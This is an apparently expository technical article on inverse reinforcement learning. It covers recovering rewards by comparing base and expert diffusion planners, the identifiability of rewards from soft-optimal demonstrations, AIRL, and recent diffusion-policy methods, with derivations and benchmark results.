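Real experts don't choose whole trajectories. They choose an action in each state, and the environment determines what happens next. A standard model, set out by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, has the expert trade return against divergence from a reference policy $\mu$, which here is the base policy. The expert maximises the expected return minus a penalty, and the penalty is a temperature times the average log ratio between the expert's action probabilities and the base's. With a temperature of 1 and no discounting, the best policy is

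$$\pi(a\mid s) = \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big),$$

where

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\exp Q(s,a)\big].$$

$Q$ is the value of taking an action, and $V$ is the value of being in a state. This expert is soft-optimal, meaning that it is exponentially more likely to take better actions but still sometimes takes worse ones.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each transition. Only the action probabilities differ between the expert and the base. When one distribution is divided by the other, the start and the transitions cancel, which leaves

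$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big].$$

In a deterministic environment, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is $r_t + V(s_{t+1})$. Each state's value then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum collapses to

$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} = R(\tau) - V(s_0),$$

because the value after the end of the episode is zero. The constant log $Z$ is therefore the value of the starting state, and in the table it is ln 1.9. This value doesn't affect the planner's choice, because all its plans start from the same state.

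Plans often end before the task is finished. The value of the last state then remains in the sum, so the log ratio is $R(\tau) + V(s_T) - V(s_0)$. This is potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, and such shaping can help a planner with a short horizon.

When outcomes are random, the values no longer cancel exactly:

$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} = R(\tau) - V(s_0) - \sum_t \big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big).$$

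The last sum is the luck in the transitions. Suppose the base chooses equally often between a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both actions have an expected return of 0, so the expert chooses as the base does, and the log ratio is 0 for all three trajectories even though their returns are 0, 2 and −2. Under the formula at the start of this section, the expert would win 98% of its gambles, which is impossible unless it controls the odds.

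Discounting also prevents the value terms from cancelling completely. The ratio weights all steps equally, but with discounting each step contributes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, so every intermediate state leaves a term of $-(1-\gamma)V(s)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state value of 50, this term is $-0.5$.

Language models meet both conditions exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and adding a token has only one outcome. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) use this to recover a reward for each token from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. They show that the token's log probability is a shaped version of the reward. Log probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum favours short answers. To correct for this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the token's log probability under a reference model, saved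 halfway through the same fine-tuning. When they changed a correct 1.2 to 2.2 in an arithmetic answer, the wrong digit received a low reward and the rewards of the surrounding tokens changed little. Further training on this reward improved the fine-tuned models on instruction-following benchmarks. However, anything the model had fully learned by the time the reference was saved adds nothing to the reward, just as a base planner that matches the expert gives a flat guide.

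### Unfinished trajectories

A guide has to steer arrays that are still full of noise, for which a return has no obvious meaning. The log ratio supplies one. Add noise of level $i$ to the base and expert trajectories alike, and compare the two noisy distributions:

$$\log\frac{p_E^i(\tau^i)}{p_B^i(\tau^i)} = \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp R(\tau^0)\mid \tau^i\big] - \log Z.$$

The expectation is over the clean base trajectories $\tau^0$ that could have produced the noisy trajectory. If a noisy trajectory is equally likely to have come from A or C, this soft value is ln 2.5, or 0.92, whereas the average of the two returns is 0.69.

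Someone who already has a reward function usually can't compute this expectation. As *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains, common guidance methods instead apply the reward to the average clean sample, which introduces a bias called the Jensen gap. In a maze, the average of a route to the left of a wall and a route to the right may go straight through the wall, so its reward is a poor guide to the reward of either route. Comparing two exact diffusion models avoids this problem because each has already learned its distribution at every noise level.

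Each model represents its distribution by a score, the gradient of the log density, which points towards more likely trajectories. The expert's score minus the base's is therefore the gradient of the soft value. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses this difference as the ground truth for testing other gradient estimates. Its toy example has three Gaussian clusters in a plane and a reward of 0.5x + 3, where x is the horizontal coordinate. Multiplying the density by the exponential of that reward moves each cluster 0.5 to the right and raises the rightmost cluster's share of the probability from 33% to about 79%. On clean samples, the score difference points right with a length of exactly 0.5 everywhere, and the constant 3 does not affect it.

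The route from two datasets to a reward therefore relies on several assumptions:

- The expert weighs trajectories exponentially, relative to this particular base. An expert who always took C in the three-trajectory example would give C a log ratio of ln 5 and the other two minus infinity, which doesn't say whether A or B is better.
- The base planner can generate everything the expert does.
- Both datasets have the same starting states and the same dynamics. Otherwise those differences enter the reward as well.
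- The dynamics are deterministic and the return is undiscounted.
- Both models have learned their scores exactly at every noise level.

### Fitting a reward to two planners

Nuti and colleagues presented a method based on this comparison at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. They define the relative reward as the function whose gradient turns the base planner's denoising process into the expert's.

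Their theory treats denoising as a continuous random process. At each moment, a drift moves the array in a definite direction, and random noise jostles it. Let $f^{(1)}$ be the base planner's drift and $f^{(2)}$ the expert's. Start both processes from the same random array and give them the same noise. Nuti and colleagues prove that exactly one correction to the base drift makes the two processes coincide at every moment, with probability 1:

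$$h(x,t) = f^{(2)}(x,t) - f^{(1)}(x,t).$$

The theorem requires the drifts and the correction to be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at a bounded rate, and the noise strength to be bounded, continuous and positive at the start. The proof subtracts one process from the other. Their noise cancels, so their accumulated drifts must agree along every path. Since the noise can move the array anywhere, the drifts must agree everywhere.

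The correction is unique only in the sense that no other correction reproduces the expert's whole denoising process. Other corrections could produce the same finished plans through different intermediate arrays. The result also takes both planners as given, and a different base planner would yield a different relative reward for the same expert.

In a diffusion planner, the drifts differ only through the scores. The guide $\rho$ should therefore satisfy

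$$\nabla\rho(x,t) = s_E(x,t) - s_B(x,t).$$

Such a function exists only if the right-hand side is a conservative field, meaning the gradient of a scalar function. Exact scores are gradients of log densities, so their difference is also a gradient, and $\rho$ is then unique up to a constant at each noise level. A neural network that outputs a score need not output a gradient. It can learn a field that circulates around a point, and no reward has that gradient, because the reward would have to increase all the way around a closed loop and yet return to its starting value.

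Nuti and colleagues handle this by taking the $L^2$ projection of the difference, which is the conservative field with the smallest squared error from it, integrated over all space. They prove that the projection is unique and that gradients of smooth functions come arbitrarily close to it. For example, the field $(0.5 - 0.1y,\ 0.1x)$ combines a steady push to the right with a rotation about the origin. Over a disc centred on the origin, its projection is the steady push alone.

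The proof assumes that the squared difference has a finite integral, but this assumption can fail in simple cases. In the toy example from *Reward Score Matching*, the difference doesn't shrink towards zero far from the clusters, so the integral is infinite. In a project report on the same work, Nuti (2023) suggests that this part of the theory could be strengthened.

The training loss avoids the difficulty by counting errors only where noisy trajectories occur:

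$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t}\Big[\big\lVert \nabla\rho_\theta(x_t,t) - \big(s_E(x_t,t) - s_B(x_t,t)\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

If the difference between the networks isn't a gradient, this weighted loss generally gives a different projection from the one in the theory. It also doesn't constrain the guide in regions without training data.

One training step works as follows:

1. Take a trajectory from the training data, pick a noise level, and add noise.
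2. Run both planners on the noisy trajectory and subtract the base's output from the expert's.
3. Compute the gradient of the guide with respect to the same trajectory.
4. Adjust the guide's parameters to bring its gradient closer to the difference.

The two planners stay fixed throughout. One variant doesn't need the original data, because the planners generate the training trajectories. If the guide is built as an average of one network's output over all the state-action pairs in the trajectory, that output gives a reward for single steps.

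In practice, Nuti and colleagues compared the planners' predicted denoised arrays instead of their scores, because this worked slightly better. The difference between the arrays is proportional to the difference between the scores, but the factor depends on the noise level, so a guidance scale of 1 no longer has the special meaning it has in the theory, and they had to tune the scale. The correct order is the expert's denoised array minus the base's, although one formula in the paper's appendix reverses this order.

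### Finding the goal in mazes

The maze experiments used four layouts with eight goals each. Nuti and colleagues trained a base planner for each layout on trips between random starts and goals. They also trained an expert planner for each goal, 32 in all, and fitted a reward to each pair of base and expert planners with five random seeds. Training a planner took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and fitting a maze reward took about two hours.

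Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer in this set-up. The same procedure generates both datasets, so if the starts match, the expert's trajectories are simply the base trajectories that happen to have the expert's goal $g$. The log ratio is then

$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau)}{p_B(\tau)} = \log p(g\mid\tau) - \log p(g),$$

which measures how strongly a trajectory suggests that its goal was $g$. A ball that turns into a dead-end corridor with $g$ at the end scores highly before it arrives, whereas the true reward pays nothing until then. The ideal relative reward is thus smoother than the true one and better suited to steering. The set-up is also favourable, since the base data include trips to every goal.

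To visualise a learned reward, Nuti and colleagues evaluated it on short pieces of base trajectories and averaged the results for each cell of the maze. After slight smoothing, the highest point was within one cell of the true goal in 125 of the 160 cases (78.12%). The rate was 78.75% in the two simpler mazes and 77.50% in the two harder ones. They give no chance rate, and landing within one cell of the goal by luck is easier in a small maze. But the rate was nearly the same in the larger mazes, which suggests that luck explains little of the result. Their 95% margin of error, 6.4 percentage points, assumes that all 160 cases are independent, but five seeds for the same goal probably aren't.

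With 10,000 recorded transitions instead of 10 million, the peak was in the right place in 75% of 24 cases. Nuti and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with little data. With only 24 cases, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the real drop in accuracy could be negligible or substantial.

They also tested whether the learned reward alone could separate expert trajectories from base ones. A simple classifier given only the reward was right 83.76% of the time on average, ranging from 65.33% to 97.26% across the experts, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the ideal reward could not give a perfect score, because some base trajectories end at the expert's goal.

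A reward that peaks in the right place may still rank everything else wrongly, and steering depends on that ranking and on the slope at each noise level. For example, the reward could peak at the goal but slope towards the wrong side of a nearby wall. The peak could also reflect only where the expert spends time, not how the expert trades one outcome against another. In the remaining 35 cases, even the peak was in the wrong place.

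In a more demanding test, reported in an appendix, Nuti and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on either the true reward or the learned one, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then measured the agents' true return.

| Maze | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.89 | 76.45 | 82% |
| U-shaped | 94.94 | 74.52 | 78% |
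| Medium | 423.21 | 276.10 | 65% |
| Large | 388.76 | 267.56 | 69% |

Agents trained on the learned reward earned an average of 73.72% of the achievable return, while a policy that acts at random earns close to nothing. This is good evidence that the reward captures the goal without help from the planner. Both AIRL rewards in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues failed a test of this kind. Still, the agents fell short of the achievable return, especially in the harder mazes. They also trained in the same mazes as the expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would still work if a wall were moved. Nuti and colleagues didn't use the learned rewards to steer the base planners in the mazes.

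### Steering simulated robots

Nuti and colleagues tested steering on three locomotion tasks from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded trajectories. The base planners learned from low-reward recordings and the expert planners from expert recordings. The researchers steered the base planners with the fitted reward and ran 512 rollouts for each of five seeds. For comparison, they used a discriminator with the same architecture as the guide, trained to tell base trajectories from expert ones.

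| Base planner | Task | Unsteered | Discriminator | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-performing | HalfCheetah | 30.38 | 30.41 | 31.65 |
| Low-performing | Hopper | 24.67 | 25.12 | 27.04 |
| Low-performing | Walker2d | 28.20 | 27.98 | 38.40 |
| Low-performing | Mean | 27.75 | 27.84 | 32.36 |
| Medium, unseen | HalfCheetah | 59.41 | 70.79 | 69.32 |
| Medium, unseen | Hopper | 58.80 | 59.42 | 64.97 |
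| Medium, unseen | Walker2d | 96.12 | 96.75 | 102.05 |
| Medium, unseen | Mean | 71.44 | 75.65 | 78.78 |

With the low-performing base, the learned reward raised the mean score by 4.61 points, about three quarters of which came from Walker2d. The lower half of the table shows results for the same rewards on better base planners that were not used to fit them. The mean rose by 7.34 points on these planners, although the discriminator did slightly better on HalfCheetah. In a further test on low-performing planners trained with new seeds, the mean rose from 28.38 to 33.50. The rewards therefore transfer between planners, even though the theory defines each one relative to a particular base.

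An ideal discriminator would contain the same log ratio as an ideal relative reward, so the trained discriminator's weak results on the low-performing base must come from how it was trained or used. One plausible reason is that a classifier is trained to predict labels, and when the two datasets are easy to tell apart, it can do this well even if its gradient is very poor. Gradient matching instead trains the guide on the gradient that the sampler will use.

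Nuti and colleagues don't report how well the expert planners perform, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. If 100 is a reference expert's score, as in the results of Janner and colleagues, steering with the learned reward closed about 6% of the gap between the low-performing base planner and the expert, and about 26% for the medium base planner. In theory, steering should have closed the whole gap.

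The shortfall may be largely due to the low-performing base, since the theory assumes that the base can generate fast running, and a planner trained on poor recordings hardly can. Errors in the fitted reward could also explain the shortfall. Steering the same base with the true reward would help to separate the two causes, but Nuti and colleagues didn't include that comparison. The larger gain with the better base is consistent with the first explanation.

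The results also depended on tuning. The reported guidance scales were between 0.2 and 0.4, and another setting switched the guide off for the last steps of denoising. Nuti and colleagues varied both and describe the results as stable, but the Hopper scores ranged from 19.65 to 25.03, and the lowest is worse than the score without steering. An experimenter can detect this only with the true reward.

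A final experiment compared two image generators, Stable Diffusion and a modified version that steers away from harmful content. They share the same weights and differ only in how they sample. The fitted reward separated their outputs with over 90% accuracy, and the images it scored lowest were typically violent or disturbing. The method thus extracts a function from any two diffusion models that behave differently, even if neither pursues a goal. The difference between two planners can likewise include the expert's habits and mistakes as well as its goal.

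### A successor for single actions

Nuti says the work's main limitation is its limited range of experiments. Chen and colleagues published the closest later method in September 2026. They replace the two trajectory planners with one diffusion policy, a diffusion model that generates single actions for a given state, and do not repeat Nuti's experiments. Their reference policy is a simple distribution with a known score, such as a uniform one, so the method needs no second diffusion model.

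The expert's action score minus the reference score equals the gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action, divided by the temperature. Chen and colleagues fit a network to this gradient and add a penalty that keeps the values of expert actions above those of slightly altered actions. They then estimate $V$ from $Q$.

The action gradient of $Q$ can't be used to compare the values of different states, because adding any function $c(s)$ to $Q$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Adding the same function to $V$ as well changes the recovered reward by $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$. This change is potential shaping with potential $-c$, averaged over the next state, and it can still shift where a guided plan ends. A separate stage of the method therefore estimates the offset $c(s)$, and the last stage computes the reward as $Q$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

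Chen and colleagues report that training on mazes and three sets of manipulation tasks was two to three times faster than with the fastest competing methods, and that the recovered rewards were as good or better. Their method produces a reward for individual state-action pairs, so using that reward in a trajectory planner would still require a guide that works on noisy trajectories.

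## Can the expert's behaviour alone reveal the reward?

Comparing two planners gives a reward relative to the base planner, but a learner with only the expert's demonstrations has nothing to compare them with. Most IRL theory deals with this harder case, and much of it concerns the range of rewards that fit the same behaviour.

### A perfect expert

In 2000, Ng and Russell studied experts who always take the best action in an environment with finitely many states and actions. They described all the state-based rewards under which a given policy is optimal. A reward of zero is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good. Another trivial solution gives a fixed reward whenever the agent does what the expert would have done. This reward reproduces the policy perfectly but contains no information about the goal.

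To choose among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell used linear programming to find the one that separates the expert's policy most clearly from other policies. That rule is a convention, and the true reward needn't satisfy it.

A perfect expert shows only which action is best. An expert who sometimes takes the second-best action reveals more about the reward, because how often they take it depends on how much better the best action is.

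### An expert who sometimes chooses worse actions

A soft-optimal expert chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\beta)$, where $Q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ is the temperature. If the expert takes one action 80% of the time and another 20%, the first is four times as likely, so with $\beta = 1$ their values differ by ln 4, or 1.386. The behaviour determines only this difference, so the values could be 1.386 and 0, or 101.386 and 100.

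When decisions follow one another, the free level also affects the difference between immediate rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that one can choose any function $V$ of the state and explain the same policy $\pi$ with the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ to both sides shows why. The left-hand side becomes the action's value, so $Q(s,a) = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s)$. An expert with these values chooses actions with exactly the probabilities $\pi$. Because those probabilities add up to 1, the soft value of the state is $V(s)$, as required. The theorem assumes that every action has positive probability and that the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

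Consider a fork in the maze where left leads to X and right leads to Y. The expert goes left 80% of the time, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula gives

$$r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right}) = \ln 4 - 0.9\,\big(V(X) - V(Y)\big).$$

| $V(X) - V(Y)$ | $r(\text{left}) - r(\text{right})$ | Why the expert usually goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | the move itself pays more |
| 1.54 | 0 | X is a better place to be |
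| 3 | −1.31 | X is so good that it makes up for a worse move |

The demonstrations cannot tell these explanations apart, because the rewards at X and Y can always be adjusted to match.

With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in total, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, which are the values of $V$ at each state.

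Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. It adds that the reward can change in any way on state-action pairs the expert has zero probability of visiting. So even unlimited demonstrations, with exact knowledge of the dynamics and the temperature, cannot rule out either kind of change to the reward.

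The freedom to choose $V$ does little harm within the original environment. Setting $V$ to zero gives $r = \beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is the log probability of the expert's action multiplied by $\beta$. If $\beta = 1$ and all plans have the same length, the sum of these rewards differs only by a constant from the log ratio between the expert and a base planner that chooses actions uniformly. The sum could therefore guide that planner to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

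But this reward function is a copy of the expert's policy, so it fails when the environment changes. If someone moves a wall, it still rewards the ball for the turns that led around the old one. Shaping normally leaves the optimal policy unchanged even in a new environment, but that guarantee does not apply here because the formula averages $V(s')$ over the old environment's transitions.

### More than one kind of evidence

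A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose X and Y are places where the ball stays forever, and that each pays a fixed reward per step. Let $d$ be the extra immediate reward for going left, and $e$ the extra reward per step at X compared with Y. With $\beta = 1$, the log odds of going left are

$$d + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e.$$

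An impatient expert with $\gamma = 0.5$ goes left 80% of the time, so $d + e = 1.386$. A patient expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ goes left 20% of the time, so $d + 9e = -1.386$. Solving the two equations gives $d = 1.733$ and $e = -0.347$. The left move therefore gives a higher immediate reward but leads to a worse state, and neither expert's behaviour alone could have shown this.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the behaviour of two soft-optimal experts who share a reward determines it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. Roughly, this requires that adding a constant be the only change to the reward that counts as shaping in both settings. The fork doesn't fully meet this condition. Because the ball never returns to the fork, adding the same amount to the reward for both actions there doesn't affect either expert's behaviour. The two experts'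 behaviour therefore determines the reward comparisons behind the choice, but not the level of reward at the fork.

The two settings must also differ enough for the estimates to be accurate. In the example, an error of 0.1 in the patient expert's log odds shifts the estimate of $d$ by only 0.0125. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the same error would shift it by 0.81.

A deadline can provide similar information, because a soft-optimal expert behaves differently as time runs out. Cao and colleagues show that these changes in behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the reward at the end. In a deterministic maze where the ball can wait at its start and reach every state within $m$ moves, a horizon of $m+1$ steps is enough. But the learner must estimate a separate policy for each time step, because pooling the actions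 from all times would hide these changes.

### A reward that depends only on the state

Many demonstration sets come from one environment and one way of discounting. An assumption about the form of the reward can then replace extra evidence. If the reward depends only on the current state, going left and going right at the fork must give the same reward. Only the middle row of the table meets this condition, so $V(X) - V(Y)$ must be 1.54.

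Such a reward doesn't always exist. With more than two actions, the requirement gives more equations than there are unknown state values, so the expert's behaviour can contradict it. The data can therefore partly test the assumption.

Even when a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. For example, a ball that must move to a neighbouring square of a chequerboard at every step alternates between black and white under any policy. Adding $c$ to the reward on black squares and subtracting $c/\gamma$ on white ones doesn't change the best policy, because the added rewards, once discounted, cancel in pairs except for a term that depends only on the colour of the starting square.

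Letting the ball wait removes this ambiguity, because from a black square it can now reach either a black or a white square in one step. More generally, two states are linked if some state leads to both in one step, and the condition is that chains of such links connect all states. Cao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment this condition is necessary and sufficient for a state-only reward to be unique up to a constant. When outcomes are random, there must also be enough independent actions to distinguish the possible next states.

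### Adversarial IRL

AIRL, which trains a policy against a classifier, tries to make use of this result. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the classifier, called the discriminator, a special form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

$D$ is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert, and $\pi$ is the current policy. One network learns $g$, the candidate reward, and another learns $h$, a potential. After each discriminator update, the policy trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. The $-\log\pi$ term encourages varied actions.

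The purpose of $h$ is to absorb the shaping, so that $g$ is left with the reward. If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert and the discriminator can only guess. $D$ is then one half everywhere, which makes $f$ equal to the expert's log probability. In a deterministic environment with $\beta = 1$ and a state-only true reward $r$, this gives

$$g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

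Moving everything that depends on $s'$ to one side gives

$$\gamma\,\big(h(s') - V(s')\big) = r(s) - g(s) + h(s) - V(s).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the next state, so $h - V$ must take the same value at every state the ball can reach from $s$. If links connect all the states, $h - V$ is one constant $k$ everywhere. Then $g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)k$, so AIRL has found the true reward up to a constant.

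The argument needs a soft-optimal expert, a true reward that depends only on the state, deterministic dynamics, linked states, perfect training and data that cover all the transitions involved. Cao and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues do not state the role of the actions precisely, and that on some readings the conditions are insufficient. For example, if there is only one action, random transitions can link all the states, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward.

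Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right optimal policy under every possible set of dynamics. *f-IRL* (2020), which matches the distribution of states the expert visits, relies on the same linking condition and also recovers the reward up to a constant.

A state-only network will misrepresent a task whose true reward penalizes energy or effort, because that penalty depends on the action. Training can also fail. In the maze tests by Gleave and colleagues, new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward did not perform well even in the original maze.

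### Reading values from a diffusion policy

Two methods from 2026 start from a diffusion policy and avoid alternating between reward and policy updates. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) present the first, EnergyFlow, in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*.

For a soft-optimal expert, the log probability of an action is $Q(s,a)/\beta$ minus a term that depends only on the state. Differentiating with respect to the action removes that term:

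$$\nabla_a \log\pi_E(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

An ordinary diffusion policy outputs the score on the left-hand side directly. EnergyFlow's network instead outputs a single number, the energy $E(s,a)$, and uses the negative of its gradient as the score. In the ideal case,

$$E(s,a) = -\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta} + c(s),$$

where $c$ is an unknown function of the state.

EnergyFlow is trained by ordinary denoising, so that the negative gradient of its energy points from the noisy action back towards the clean one. Because the learned field is defined as a gradient, it cannot circulate, so EnergyFlow doesn't need the projection used by Nuti and colleagues.

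Ji and colleagues also argue that this constraint improves generalisation. Their error bound for unconstrained fields grows with the square root of the number of action dimensions, while their bound for gradient fields depends on how steeply the network's features can change. But they sum that steepness over all action dimensions, so the total may well grow at the same rate. Even a smaller upper bound wouldn't prove that the error itself is smaller.

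### Errors within a state

Ji and colleagues prove that if the learned score is never wrong by more than $\eta$, the energy difference between two actions in the same state is wrong by at most $\eta$ times the distance between the actions. They show this by adding up the score error along a straight line from one action to the other.

With $\eta = 0.1$ and two actions a distance of 2 apart, the error is at most 0.2. In the 80/20 example, the estimate of ln 4 would then lie between 1.19 and 1.59, so the estimated probability of the favourite action would be between 77% and 83%. But an error of 0.2 could reverse a true preference of 0.1.

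The bound depends on the largest error anywhere on the line, including at actions the expert never takes. Ji and colleagues call this assumption mild because a neural network's output changes at a bounded rate. That keeps the error finite on a bounded set of actions, but the error can still be large.

Suppose the expert steers around an obstacle with one-dimensional actions that cluster near −1 in 80% of cases and near +1 in the rest, each cluster having a standard deviation of 0.1. Halfway between the clusters, each one's density is $e^{-50}$ of its peak, so the training data contain practically no clean actions there. Yet the preference for one side depends on the score in that gap. The score changes direction at 0 for an even split and at about 0.007 for the 80/20 split, so an error of only 0.007 in locating that point can hide the whole preference.

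Adding more noise fills the gap, but the score of the noisy actions then no longer equals the gradient of $Q$, so Ji and colleagues evaluate the energy with almost no noise. The problem is less serious when the expert's good actions form a single cluster.

### Differences between states

The unknown $c(s)$ is the same state offset that Chen and colleagues' method has to estimate. Suppose the expert chooses among the same actions with the same probabilities in two states, one beside the goal and the other in a dead end. The actions then have the same scores in both states, although one state may be far more valuable. Ji and colleagues therefore claim to rank actions correctly only within a state.

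This matters more for a trajectory planner than for a policy, because a policy only compares actions in its current state, whereas guidance also shifts the future states in a plan. Guiding with the summed energies would pull those states in arbitrary directions, because the slope of $c$ is arbitrary. Summing $Q$ would also be wrong, because each $Q$ already includes later rewards and the sum would count them repeatedly.

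EnergyFlow's answer is to subtract the average energy of random actions in the same state. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = -E(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a'}[E(s,a')].$$

Ji and colleagues estimate the average from 16 random actions. The unknown $c(s)$ appears in both terms and cancels. But this doesn't restore the true differences between states. It replaces them with a convention, which two equally weighted actions can illustrate:

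| Expert's split | Log probabilities | Centred rewards | Bonus over log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | −0.69 and −0.69 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| 80/20 | −0.22 and −1.61 | 0.69 and −0.69 | 0.92 |
| 99/1 | −0.01 and −4.61 | 2.30 and −2.30 | 2.31 |

The log probabilities are a valid reward for explaining the expert's behaviour, as the case $V = 0$ showed. Centring them adds a bonus that is larger in states where the expert is more decisive. In general, this bonus isn't a shaping term, so it can change the optimal policy. For example, an agent might earn more reward by returning to a state where one action is clearly right than by finishing the task. Subtracting the soft value instead of the plain average would also cancel $c(s)$, but would leave the log probabilities without the bonus.

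Ji and colleagues tested the reward on two simulated robot-manipulation tasks from RoboMimic. They trained agents for 200,000 steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early, while those trained on the centred reward came close to the success rate achieved with a hand-designed dense reward. The best version also included the true reward for success, so it used more than expert data. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain to basing the reward on state transitions, but the formula contains no next state.

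On the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, SAC succeeded 95.3% of the time, the same rate as the diffusion policy that supplied the reward. The result depended on the diffusion time used to evaluate the energy. Changing it from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the success rate to 88.4%, although the noise schedule raises the noise only from 0.0101 to 0.0107 between those times. Such a small change in noise is unlikely to explain the drop, so the score may be less stable than it looks.

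The broader comparisons test how well the diffusion policy imitates the expert. The figures below are average success rates over five tasks in RoboMimic and five in Meta-World, another manipulation benchmark.

| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| Flow Policy | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| IQ-Learn | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| NEAR | 66.5% | 63.6% |
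| EBIL | 61.7% | 60.9% |

The last three methods also learn rewards, values or energies from demonstrations. EnergyFlow beats them easily, but it leads the ordinary Diffusion Policy by about two points. Using the energy therefore doesn't seem to reduce imitation quality. The figures are much weaker evidence about whether the reward is right, and the baselines include neither GAIL nor AIRL.

### Estimating the missing offset

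The loop-free method by Chen and colleagues estimates the state offset instead of averaging it away. It first needs the soft value of each state, which involves an average of exponentials over all actions. For each state, Chen and colleagues find the number $v$ that minimises the average of

$$e^z - z - 1, \qquad z = \frac{\hat Q(s,a) - v}{\beta},$$

over actions from the reference policy. The minimum occurs where the average of $e^z$ is 1, and that value of $v$ is the soft value $\hat V(s)$.

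A further network then learns an offset $b(s)$, which implies the reward

$$\hat r = \hat Q(s,a) + b(s) - \gamma\,\big(\hat V(s') + b(s')\big).$$

Training minimises the square of this reward and penalises large offsets. It also pushes $Q$ towards zero in absorbing states, where the episode is over and no more reward can be earned.

Chen and colleagues describe this as enforcing consistency with the dynamics. But the theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that every choice of offset gives a reward consistent with the expert's policy. The choice depends mainly on the preference for small rewards. Knowing the absorbing states adds information, but it fixes the level only in those states.

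For example, suppose the expert's two actions both end the episode, and their true rewards are 10 and 8.61. The expert chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. If the data contain both actions equally often and the penalty on offsets is negligible, the method will recover rewards of about 0.69 and −0.69. These differ by the right amount, but both are about 9.3 too low, so a new shortcut to this state would look much less attractive than it should.

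*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses least squares to pick one of the equivalent rewards, and it gives finite-sample bounds on the error in estimating that reward. The selected reward may still be far from the true one.

Chen and colleagues give no error bound, but a partial one follows from their last step. If the calibrated $Q$ is wrong by at most $\delta$ everywhere, the soft value is also wrong by at most $\delta$, so the reward is wrong by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$. This bound leaves out the error from fitting the value and reward networks, and $\delta$ includes any error in the offset, which the demonstrations do not determine.

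### How close the recovered rewards came

Chen and colleagues tested their method on three mazes, a robot kitchen, a simulated hand turning a pen, and Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 19 for the kitchen and 200 for each of the other two tasks. Averaged over the six tasks, the recovered rewards had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards on the same state-action samples. The best of the eight baselines reached 0.69 and AIRL reached 0.66. Removing the offset made the results worse on every type of task.

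These results are encouraging because shaping can lower the correlation between single-step rewards. The preference for small rewards seems to suit these benchmarks. But the correlations did not predict how well agents trained on the rewards would perform. The table gives the success rates of SAC policies under the default settings.

| Maze | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Success rate |
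|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 0.83 | 0.91 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.87 | 31% |

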